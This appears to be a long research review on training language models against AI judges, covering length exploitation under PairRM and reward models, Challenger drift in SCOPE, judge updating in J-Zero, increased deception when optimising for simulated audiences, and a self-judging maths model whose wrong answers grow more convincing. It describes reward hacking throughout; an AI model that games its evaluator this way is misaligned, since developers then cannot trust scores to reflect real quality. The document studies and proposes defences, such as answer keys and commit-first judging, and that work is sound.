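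To hedge like this, a developer needs a list of the preferences that might be true. A group of judges that disagree could supply one, but it wouldn't protect against errors they all share. The guarantees that Hosseini and colleagues prove for choosing among a model's samples without retraining it also depend on coverage.

New labels can show which problem is real, but changing the opponent cannot. In the four-answer example, a single human comparison between c and d would be enough, because c always wins in the first problem and d always wins in the second. More comparisons among a, b and c would not help, however many were collected.

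## Evidence from training against a separate fixed judge

In 2024, Wu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this case. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct by self-play, with the small preference model PairRM as a fixed judge. They also trained the same starting model with two other methods under the same judge. PairRM rated each new version above the one before it with all three methods, but by separate measures only one method kept producing better versions.

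### Three methods under one judge

In each of three training rounds, the current model wrote five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, PairRM compared them, and training used the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The opponent changed every round while the judge stayed the same. Wu and colleagues did this with their own method, with DPO and with identity preference optimization (IPO). They also chose the training settings for all three using PairRM's verdicts on held-out prompts, so the judge influenced which models they kept as well as how they trained them.

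Two benchmarks provided separate measures of quality. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers to 805 prompts with its own. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with an answer key. AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Method and round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | GSM8K |
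|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 | 41.9% |
| Self-play, round 1 | 24.8% | 23.5% | 1,855 | 43.8% |
| Self-play, round 2 | 26.9% | 27.6% | 2,019 | 44.4% |
| Self-play, round 3 | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 | 42.7% |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.8% | 20.4% | 1,723 | 40.3% |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.2% | 24.5% | 2,028 | 40.0% |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 | 32.3% |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.8% | 20.8% | 1,693 | 43.8% |
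| IPO, round 2 | 21.1% | 23.4% | 2,660 | 39.2% |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.1% | 22.5% | 2,760 | 37.5% |

The IPO run looks most like the drift in the three-answer game. Its length-controlled win rate peaked in the first round and then fell, while its answers grew by 63 percent. With PairRM as the judge, however, each IPO version beat the previous one, and by the third round the IPO model beat even the self-play model. Wu and colleagues conclude that IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers.

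This run is especially relevant because Calandriello and colleagues proved an equivalence between IPO and self-play. The equivalence holds only loosely here, because training used the answers the judge ranked highest and lowest out of five, all written at the start of the round.

The drift was partial, since the IPO model still had a higher length-controlled win rate after three rounds than the starting model. With 805 prompts, chance alone can shift a win rate by a point or two, so DPO's drop in the third round may mean little by itself. The fall in DPO's mathematics score, from 41.9 to 32.3 percent, is much too large to be due to chance. But Wu and colleagues suggest that training on preferences may weaken some of a model's other abilities, so the fall does not prove that PairRM preferred wrong solutions.

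All three methods used the same judge and changed opponents on the same schedule, so neither the judge nor the schedule explains why their results differed so much. The main difference was the loss function. Wu and colleagues say their method's update provides stronger regularization, which restrains how far training can move the model.

They also tested whether their final model had over-optimized PairRM by having the model write 16 answers to each prompt and letting PairRM choose one. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.5 to 32.1 percent, so PairRM's choices among the model's own answers were still useful, at least as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. But the gain was only 3.6 points, compared with 5.3 for the starting model. The gain was also 3.6 points for a DPO model that Snorkel AI had trained with PairRM, and whose answers averaged 2,736 characters. A judge can evidently remain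 useful for choosing among a model's answers after they have become much longer.

### What length-controlled scoring can rule out

In a variation on the self-play run, Wu and colleagues estimated each answer's win rate from either two or five sampled answers. After three rounds, the five-sample version had a raw win rate of 31.0 percent and the two-sample version had 28.2 percent, but the five-sample version's answers were about 10 percent longer. Controlling for length removed nearly all of the apparent advantage, with win rates of 28.5 and 28.3 percent respectively.

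The length correction can show that a gain is not just a reward for length, but it cannot rule out gains from headings, a confident tone or any other feature that PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo both overrate. If the empty answer in the bridge example were as long as the accurate one, the correction would not change its score. The correction also did not stop the null model that Zheng and colleagues built from scoring well.

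Adjusting for length can also hide a real improvement, since some answers are longer because they include something the user needed. This is why the mathematics scores matter, even though they cover a narrow skill.

### Length growth in later training

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, saw much faster growth. They trained OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds of DPO. The judge was Starling-RM-34B, a fixed reward model that scores each answer separately. The first round used existing answers from a dataset, and the later rounds used pairs of answers from the latest model.

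By the third round, the average answer had reached about 5,600 characters, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's. The model won 57.6 percent of its AlpacaEval comparisons with GPT-4, or 45.5 percent after the length correction, still far above the starting model's 17.7 percent. But on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user questions, it won 18.1 percent of comparisons, less than the 22.1 percent won by a model trained only on the first round's data.

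One of the long answers explains why the moon is visible during the day. It gives six numbered reasons, a summary and then further factors such as pollution. It also states that a full moon is easier to see in daytime, although a full moon rises at about sunset. A judge that rewards thorough-looking lists could easily score this above a correct two-sentence answer.

Liu and colleagues then added a penalty based on the difference in length between the winning and losing answers. Average length stayed near 2,000 characters, and the length-controlled win rate reached 50.5 percent, but the GSM8K score fell from 72.0 to 65.8 percent over the three rounds. They don't give a GSM8K score for the run without the penalty, so the drop could be due to the judge, the repeated training or the penalty, which may discourage the model from writing out its working.

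Some of the length growth in the DPO runs may come from the loss function rather than the judge. In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model without any judge, treating an answer the model writes with a hint as better than one it writes without. They still average DPO's log-probabilities over tokens, because long winning answers otherwise have too much influence on training.

That explanation does not apply to *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO and still needed a length control. Its Solver model answers open-ended questions using a search tool. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, reads a source document that the Solver has not seen, writes a rubric from it and grades each answer separately. A different model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored the results on eight benchmarks.

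The length control multiplies the rubric score by a factor L. For an answer of up to 1,024 tokens, L is 1. Between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens it falls smoothly:

L = 0.05 + 0.475 · (1 + cos(π · (length − 1,024) / 1,024))

An answer of 1,536 tokens, halfway through the range, keeps 52.5 percent of its rubric score, so it must satisfy almost twice as much of the rubric as a short answer to earn the same reward. Answers longer than the range keep only 5 percent.

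With the length control, Qwen3-8B's average benchmark score rose from 37.7 to 43.1 over three rounds. Without it, the model did about as well for two rounds, then fell to 32.8 in the third, below its starting point. A two-round experiment would have made the control look unnecessary. The judge gave longer answers higher scores, so the Solver wrote longer answers and, because its context window was fixed in size, eventually cut back its reasoning to make room for them.

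Length growth was therefore still a problem in 2026, at least when the judge was a small open model. Training against a judge that favors shorter answers, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Soumik's tests, might instead make answers too short.

### When the opponent sets the tasks

The Solver's opponent in SCOPE is a second model, the Challenger, which writes the tasks rather than rival answers. Both start from the same model. The Challenger gets the highest reward when the Solver's average rubric score is one half, so it learns to write tasks of medium difficulty.

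Kwan and colleagues tested whether the Solver's opponent, the Challenger, has to keep learning. They trained both models for one round, then either kept training both or froze the Challenger and trained only the Solver. Both runs used the same judge.

| | Benchmark score after round 1 | Benchmark score after round 3 | Judge's average score in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger keeps learning | 39.7 | 43.1 | 0.48 |
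| Challenger frozen | 39.7 | 40.5 | 0.71 |

The judge's scores were higher in the run with the frozen Challenger, even though the Solver improved less, because the tasks had become too easy. When the Challenger kept learning, the scores stayed near one half, much like a model's win rate against itself. The cause here is the Challenger's reward rather than the symmetry rule, but in both cases a developer can't tell from the training score whether the model is improving.

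Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing fixed and moving opponents under one judge, and training against the moving opponent worked better. But it is weak evidence about drift toward a blind spot, because harder tasks gave the Solver more to learn, whereas in preference self-play a changing opponent changes which answers win.

An opponent that sets tasks can also exploit the judge. Kwan and colleagues normally have the judge reject tasks that are ambiguous or unrelated to the source document. When they removed these checks, the Challenger drifted toward generic tasks that did not use the document but still produced medium scores. The Solver's benchmark score fell to 37.4 in the third round, slightly below the starting model's.

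The quality of the rubrics mattered more than the size of the model that applied them. Varying the grader's size between 4 and 32 billion parameters changed the benchmark average by at most 0.7 points, but the average fell by 2.8 points when a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics. Its rubrics often left out facts from the document. This creates a blind spot, because even a grader that applies such a rubric accurately can accept almost any answer on the right topic.

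With the checks and the length control in place, Kwan and colleagues extended the Qwen3-8B run to six rounds. The average rose in every round and reached 44.8, although the gains shrank from 2.0 points to 0.4. Once the researchers had blocked the exploits they knew about, training against a fixed judge with known weaknesses did not lower the average within six rounds.

### Freezing or updating the judge

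*J-Zero* has the same two players but also tests whether the judge should change. The Challenger's reward is higher when the judge scores the Solver's answers poorly, with a penalty for repetitive tasks. The Solver's reward for each answer is the judge's score. Both players start from Qwen3-4B-Base, and the judge is Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

Each round trains the Challenger for 5 steps, the Solver for 15 and the judge for 8. The judge learns from pairs of answers that the researchers rank by how the system produced them, without asking the judge. Half of the pairs are of each kind:

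- In role pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver trains to answer tasks.
- In subtask pairs, the Challenger splits a task into parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the answer the Solver gives in one attempt.

Training then adjusts the judge's score J to make the supposed winner, y⁺, score higher than the supposed loser, y⁻, by minimizing

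−log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻))

The rankings are assumptions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 check them, showing it each pair in both orders and dropping ties. In the first round, it agreed with 87.9 percent of the role pairs but only 21.1 percent of the subtask pairs. With equal numbers of each, only slightly more than half of the judge's training labels were right. The subtask labels were mostly wrong for three rounds because the Solver was not yet good enough at the subtasks. Agreement on these pairs passed 50 percent in the fourth round and later reached 70 to 80 percent. Agreement on role pairs meanwhile fell to about 66 percent.

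Another weakness of role pairs is that they count the Solver's answer as better even if the Solver has learned to exploit the judge. The update would then make the judge favour the exploit even more. Claude continued to prefer the Solver's answers, which suggests that this was not the main effect, unless Claude had the same blind spot.

The researchers compared the full system with a version whose judge stayed frozen, and repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter judge. They tested the models on 11 verifiable benchmarks, such as mathematics and instruction following, and 3 unverifiable ones, such as creative writing. Two language models not used in training judged the responses to the unverifiable tasks.

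| | Verifiable tasks | Unverifiable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| 8B judge, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8B judge, updated | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3B judge, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3B judge, updated | 52.62 | 22.33 |

With the 8B judge, the two versions improved at nearly the same rate for three rounds. The frozen version then levelled off, while the full system kept improving through round ten. The frozen version ended 1.66 points lower on verifiable tasks and 4.44 points lower on unverifiable ones. The first three rounds were also when most subtask labels were wrong, so those labels did no visible damage.

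With the frozen judge, performance levelled off, but the model still finished 7.8 points above the starting model on verifiable tasks and 6.8 points above it on unverifiable ones. The experiment could hardly have shown a decline, because the researchers stopped each run once its average on either group of tasks began to drop, kept the last checkpoint before the drop and plotted the results only up to that point. This is a sensible way to obtain a good model, but studying drift requires training past the peak. In the three-answer game under judge 1, for example, the true win rate also levels off briefly before it falls.

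*J-Zero* attributes the plateau to a ceiling on the frozen judge's ability to distinguish the Solver's better answers from its worse ones as the Solver improves. If so, a less capable judge should have a lower ceiling, but the model trained with the frozen 3B judge scored 3.2 points higher on unverifiable tasks than the one trained with the frozen 8B judge. Size is only a rough guide to ability, and Shang and colleagues found that even a reward model's measured accuracy is a poor predictor of the gains from training.

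Early peaks also occur without a judge. In the same experiments, Huang, Liu and colleagues' method peaked in the second round and then declined. So did R-Zero, which rewards answers that agree with the majority of the model's own attempts. A plateau or decline is therefore not enough to show that a judge is faulty. The comparison between frozen and updated judges is better evidence because the researchers changed only the judge.

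They also tested the judge on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark for reward models. In its hard comparisons, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. The original judge chose correctly in 85.1 percent of these, and the final judge in 89.9 percent. On easy comparisons, where the better answer is also the more elaborate one, accuracy fell from 97.4 to 96.7 percent. Updating the judge reduced a bias that a policy could exploit, but the researchers did not check whether the Solver had exploited it when the judge was frozen.

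### Competing for an audience

The experiments so far mostly used independent measures of general quality. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for specific kinds of harm. They had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. Each model wrote two messages from the same source, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. Training made the model more likely to write the message that most of the audience chose. In one version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

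A different model, GPT-4o, then checked messages written from new sources against those sources and flagged harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Win rate against starting model | Share of messages flagged, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
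| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populism: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populism: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% to 1.4% |

Misalignment rose in nine of the ten cases, even though the models were instructed to remain truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, a material not mentioned in the product description. In a post about a bombing, it changed the death toll from 78 to 80.

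Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Each test used 1,024 sources, so Qwen's misrepresentation rose from about 9 flagged pitches to 13. The link between success and harm is also uneven, since Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more often. The paper's abstract reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method with the 6.3 percent gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent.

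El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of by biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by an average of 19 and 18 percent respectively. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

Whether the audience had a blind spot depends on whose preference counts as the true one. The simulated buyers saw the two pitches but not the product description, so they could not have known that the silicone was invented. El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to human participants, who chose the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2 percent of the time, almost exactly as the simulation had predicted. Buyers who knew the facts might well have chosen differently. Human raters can miss the same errors as a model if they cannot check the claims.

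The competing messages in this experiment both came from the starting model, and training lasted a single round, so the model never faced an opponent that changed during training. Even so, training it to prefer the more popular message apparently increased some false claims.

### The missing comparison

A fixed judge's bias can make a model worse while the judge's scores rise steadily, and this happened with several training methods. It is still unknown how much the opponent contributes, because each study varied something other than the opponent.

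| Study | What competed | Judge | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Answers from the current model | Fixed, compares pairs | Loss function |
| Liu and colleagues | Answers from the current model | Fixed, scores single answers | Length penalty |
| Kwan and colleagues | A task writer and an answerer | Fixed, grades with rubrics | Length control, task checks, learning of the task writer |
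| *J-Zero* | A task writer and an answerer | Fixed or updated, scores single answers | Updating of the judge |
| El and Zou | Answers from the starting model | Fixed simulated audience | Training method and audience |

The missing control is a pair of runs with the same judge and budget, one with a fixed opponent and one with a moving opponent. Munos and colleagues came close when they mixed the starting model into the opponent. However, they measured quality only with another language model, and none of their runs showed a decline.

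PairRM would be a good judge for such a test because it has a known bias toward longer answers, and its preferences between answers need not fit any single set of rewards for those answers. With a judge that gives each answer a single reward, such as Starling-RM or Skywork-Reward, the opponent could change only the speed of the drift.

One run could compare each new answer with other answers from the current model, and the other could compare it with stored answers from the starting model. Both would need the same prompts, number of comparisons, number of updates and anchor for the KL penalty. In the method of Wu and colleagues, the anchor moves along with the opponent, so freezing both at once would not show which one mattered. Training would have to continue past the peak and be repeated several times, with a held-out check such as an answer key.

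If the moving opponent causes the drift, as it does under judge 1 in the three-answer game, answers should get longer and accuracy should fall mainly in the first run. If PairRM overrates long answers mostly when they are compared with weak ones, as judge 2 does with empty answers, the run with stored answers should do worse. Similar declines in both runs would suggest that the judge alone causes the drift.

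## The mathematics experiment with a self-judging model

An answer key is a useful held-out check because even a persuasive wrong answer doesn't match it. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou used an answer key to audit a model trained on its own verdicts. The model's approval of its own answers rose steeply while its accuracy stayed the same.

### Training on its own verdicts

The main runs used Qwen3-4B and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that Wu and colleagues also used as a check. Each run had two rounds.

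1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems. Its usual reasoning mode was off, and it had to return only a final answer and a trace of its working.
2. The model then acted as judge. It read the problem, the answer and the trace, without an answer key, and gave a score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance.
3. For each problem, Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected one, and DPO trained the model to favour the accepted one.

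Zhou checked the model's answers to 1,319 separate test problems against the answer key, which neither the writer nor the judge ever saw. The table gives averages over three runs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that matched the key | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Difference | 50.7 points | 73.6 points |

Accuracy fell by about nine problems out of 1,319, which could easily be chance. The model did not get worse at mathematics, so this failure is milder than both the drift in the three-answer game and the late collapse in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), where accuracy dropped sharply as the reward kept rising.

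A control run used the answer key instead of the judge to choose the training pairs. The inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's approval caused the inflation, not DPO itself. The small gain also suggests that such short training could not have taught the model much mathematics under any reward.

The low accuracy is partly due to the set-up. Qwen3-4B solves 93 percent of these problems when it can reason before answering. Switching off its reasoning produced many wrong answers for the judge to accept, so the figures don't show how often self-judging fails in ordinary use.

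Another difference from preference self-play is that this judge scores one answer at a time. A problem yields a training pair only if the judge accepts at least one of the four answers and rejects at least one. If the four verdicts were independent, about 94 of the 128 problems would yield a pair at the starting acceptance rate and only about 29 at the final one. Verdicts on the same problem probably agree more often than independent ones would, which would leave even fewer pairs. This training therefore has fewer pairs to use as the judge accepts more answers, whereas a judge that compares answers can still produce pairs by preferring the more polished of two bad ones.

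### The judge–truth gap

The difference in the last row of the table is the judge–truth gap, the judge's acceptance rate minus the true accuracy. Let a be the accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a · (1 − FNR) of all answers correctly and (1 − a) · FPR wrongly. Adding these and subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a) · FPR − a · FNR

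Before training, the judge accepted about 65 percent of wrong answers, so the first term is 0.791 × 0.65 ≈ 0.514. The gap was 0.507, which leaves only about 0.007 for the second term. The judge therefore rejected a few percent of the correct answers, and almost the whole gap came from accepting wrong ones.

Zhou reports that the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose to 91 percent, but the averages in the table imply at least 92 percent (0.736 / 0.798), even if the judge accepted every correct answer. The two figures probably cover different sets of runs.

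Since FPR cannot exceed one and FNR cannot be negative, the gap has a ceiling:

gap ≤ 1 − a

The gap can't exceed the share of problems the model gets wrong, and it reaches this ceiling when the judge accepts every answer. The gap was 64 percent of the ceiling before training and 92 percent afterwards. The ceiling also explains why Zhou found only small gaps when the model reasoned step by step. A model that solves 93 percent of the problems can't have a gap above 7 points, however poor its judge.

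A poor judge can therefore have a small gap. If a model is 95 percent accurate, a judge that accepts every answer has a gap of only 5 points, yet catches no errors. Opposite errors can also cancel out. At 50 percent accuracy, a judge that accepts a fifth of wrong answers and rejects a fifth of correct ones has a gap of zero. A developer with an answer key should check both error rates as well as the gap.

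Bigger models did not escape. Zhou repeated the experiment at four sizes on 128 test problems, which were somewhat easier than the full set.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accepted after | Gap after, as share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.0% | 15.9% | 79.4% | 76% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.5% | 29.9% | 90.9% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0% | 33.1% | 95.1% | 93% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.2% | 39.1% | 92.2% | 87% |

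The largest model had the smallest gap in points, but mainly because it made fewer mistakes. Its judge still approved most of them.

### Other models, other tasks and selection without training

The result doesn't appear every time. Zhou ran the same procedure five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, and tested it on 256 problems.

| Run | Accepted, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
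|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% to 81.3% | 24.2% to 23.4% |
| 2 | 65.6% to 86.3% | 24.2% to 23.4% |
| 3 | 65.2% to 59.8% | 24.2% to 23.0% |
| 4 | 65.2% to 81.6% | 24.2% to 25.4% |
| 5 | 65.2% to 64.1% | 24.2% to 24.2% |

Acceptance rose clearly in three of the five runs and not at all in the other two, although the runs differed only in their random seed. In the three inflated runs, answers also grew longer, and the share that reached the length limit rose from 14 percent to at least 40 percent. Whether a short run reaches the blind spot seems to depend partly on luck, as it did for rare answers in the three-answer game. Zhou found no such inflation on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

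The pattern also appeared in code, without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and judged them itself. Hidden unit tests showed which programs worked. With a single program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points higher than the pass rate. When the judge picked the program it rated best out of 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points. It accepted about 88 percent of these picks, but only 29 percent passed the tests. A random program passed 27 percent of the time, so the judge's selection barely improved the pass rate.

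The wording of the judge's instructions mattered as much as the choice of judge. Llama-3.1-8B judged the same programs under a strict prompt and a lenient one. Under the strict prompt, it rejected so many that the gap was −11 points. Under the lenient prompt, the gap was +72 points.

Zhou calls the mathematics training self-play, but no run compared the model's new answers with stored answers from the starting model, so the experiment can't show what a changing opponent adds. The code test involved only selection among fixed programs, with no opponent and no learning, yet the judge's approval still diverged from actual correctness. This kind of inflation evidently doesn't require a changing opponent. Because the judge scores each answer separately, an opponent could have changed only the speed of the drift.

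### Whether the judge changed or the answers did

An acceptance rate can rise because the answers have become more convincing or because the judge has become more lenient. The judge could have become more lenient here if training changed its weights along with the writer's. *What Is Missing* (2026) distinguishes a fixed judge, which is the frozen starting model, from a moving judge, which is the current model, but Zhou does not state which one the experiment used. If the judge was moving, the main runs are not an example of training against a fixed judge.

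Zhou also tested the model's answers on outside judges. Llama-3.1-8B, which took no part in training, accepted 48 percent of the wrong answers the model gave before training and 57 percent of those it gave afterwards. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose from 76 to 92 percent. Qwen3-14B, a larger relative of the trained model, accepted 77 percent of the wrong answers given after training. Llama and Gemma had not changed, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing.

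However, the model's own acceptance of wrong answers rose by 26 points, compared with 9 for Llama and 16 for Gemma. The extra rise could mean that the answers had adapted to the Qwen judge's particular weaknesses, or that the judge had become more lenient. These figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

In another set of runs, Zhou trained the Qwen model with Llama as the judge. Updates to the writer could not alter this judge, so these runs are the closest to the fixed-judge case. The gap averaged 40 points after training, but Llama's acceptance rate at the start already implies a gap of up to 38 points. Using a separate judge therefore did not close the gap, but these runs are weak evidence that training widened it.

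Training created some new errors that the judges shared. On 255 test problems, the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted a wrong answer after training, although at least one had rejected the answer given before training. On 117 of those problems, all three had rejected the earlier answer. A stronger model's mistakes may also be harder for a judge to spot, even if the model never trained against that judge. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that, working without reference answers, rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17 percent from a strong one.

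### Why more judges did not help

Zhou tested a strict ensemble that accepted an answer only when the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all did. After the model had trained on its own verdicts, the ensemble still accepted 55 percent of wrong answers in the best of three runs and 65 percent on average. In the best run it accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 if the judges' errors had been unrelated. Llama alone accepted 57 percent in that run, so the other two judges caught almost none of the wrong answers that Llama missed.

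Zhou then used the ensemble's verdict as the training reward. Averaged over three runs, the share of wrong answers the ensemble accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent, while accuracy did not change. The ensemble had accepted 65 percent when the model trained only on its own verdicts, so rewarding the ensemble's approval taught the model to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not part of the ensemble, also rose, from 56 to 85 percent.

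A short proof explains why stricter voting might not be enough. Suppose every judge responds to the same signal s, which measures how plausible an answer looks. Judge i accepts with probability qᵢ(s), which never falls as s rises, and the verdicts are independent once s is known. The judges' votes are combined by a monotone rule, meaning that an extra vote to accept can never turn the group's verdict into a rejection. The rule also accepts whenever every judge does. Then

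P(group accepts | s) ≥ q₁(s) · q₂(s) · … · qₙ(s)

and the left-hand side never falls as s rises. To see why, give each judge a random number between 0 and 1 and let it accept when that number is at most qᵢ(s). If s rises while the random numbers stay the same, some rejections may become acceptances, but no acceptance becomes a rejection.

Suppose three judges each independently accept a wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A majority accepts it 65 percent of the time, and all three accept it 22 percent of the time. If training makes the answer plausible enough for each judge to accept it 95 percent of the time, these figures rise to 99 and 86 percent. Requiring unanimity delays the failure, but a policy that can keep making its wrong answers more plausible eventually gets all three judges to accept them.

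The proof assumes that all the judges respond to plausibility, so it doesn't cover a judge that responds to something else, such as whether the answer matches its own solution. The ensemble also stays safe if one judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers levels off well below 100 percent, however plausible the answers become. Llama's rate of 57 percent after training on the model's own verdicts may have been such a plateau, or it may still have been rising.

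Language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different developers, so choosing more accurate judges may make an ensemble less diverse.

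The cost of correlation has a simple formula. If J judges have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, their average is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. As J grows, this approaches 1/ρ and no more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.38 on tests of language inference, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones and any number of them worth at most 2.6. Panels of human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8. Between Zhou's three judges, the correlations on wrong answers were 0.29 to 0.38.

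Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that a developer can't detect an error shared by all the judges from their scores alone. They write each judge's score as the answer's true quality plus that judge's error. Adding an amount to the quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. An excellent answer and one that every judge overrates by the same amount can therefore receive identical scores. Disagreement between judges, which Formenti and colleagues used to search for errors, is also the same in both cases. Only an outside measure, such as an answer key, can distinguish them.

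### Committing to an answer first

Zhou first tried to remedy this by telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, and to reject the answer if unsure. On 128 test problems, this judge still accepted 71.9 percent of the trained model's wrong answers.

Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate, and counted the candidate as accepted only if the two matched. Acceptance of wrong answers fell to 1.2 percent, which is about one answer in a sample of this size. The judge could still see the candidate throughout, and its own answer was correct 97 percent of the time. Hiding the candidate worked equally well. On the full test set, that version accepted about 1 percent of wrong answers and 97 percent of correct ones.

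Matching works because the judge accepts a wrong candidate only if it makes the same mistake. It therefore can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong itself, which Zhou puts at about 7 percent for a judge that solves them independently. The judge that was only told to recompute accepted ten times as many, so it can't have relied on independent solutions.

Zhou attributes this to anchoring, meaning that once the judge has read an answer, it assesses how plausible that answer looks. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) supports this explanation, since a visible chain of reasoning misled models in much the same way whether they were judging their own answer or another model's. An instruction to recompute may be too weak to prevent anchoring. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge can ignore the text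 of a rubric but not a required order of writing.

The comparison does not completely isolate anchoring, because the remedy both changed the order of writing and replaced the judge's opinion with a mechanical match. The match alone would block many plausible wrong answers. The ordinary judge also had only 256 tokens for its verdict. If the judge that was told to recompute had the same limit, it had little room to do so.

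Zhou also used the hidden-candidate version as the training reward. Across three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, while the share of wrong answers accepted by the ordinary reward on the same problems rose from 65 to 89 percent. The better judge prevented false approval, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

### When the judge cannot solve the task

In the mathematics experiment, the judge was much better at the task than the writer because only the judge could reason. Qwen3-4B, which played both roles, solved 93 percent of the problems with reasoning and about 21 percent without it. In ordinary training the writer and the judge would both reason, and the judge would often fail on the problems that the writer got wrong.

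The code problems were a harder test because the judges often couldn't solve them. Committing first reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B's favourite of 16 programs from 37.8 to 22.7 points, but raised it from 58.8 to 63.7 points for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The gap for Qwen3-14B was 22.5 points, about the same as for the 8B model.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same weakness in a stronger judge. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight short Python programs in each of twelve rounds, and the two best from each round served as examples for the next. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel counted the programs that scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests.

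| Task | Ordinary judge, two runs | Judge commits first, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
| Reading durations from text | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the winning program wrongly merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. On the second task, the judge's own solution wrongly accepted badly formed durations. In one run, the search settled on this mistake, and the programs ended with the same hidden-test score as the judge's solution, 0.667, while the evaluator's score was 0.99.

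When Gozel asked the judge to solve each task three times, it solved the interval task once and never solved the duration task. The success on the interval task may therefore be partly luck, since a different attempt could have committed the judge to a faulty solution. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task all three times. When it served as the ordinary judge on that task, only 4 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The study covered only four tasks, only two of which showed any gap, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. But the test is cheap and easy to copy. Before relying on a judge, a developer can ask it to do the task and check its answers.

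Gozel also examined 24 judge configurations that come with eight popular evaluation frameworks. None requires the judge to commit to an answer before seeing the candidate answer. Nine tell it to work through the problem with the candidate answer already visible, much like the version that failed in Zhou's test.

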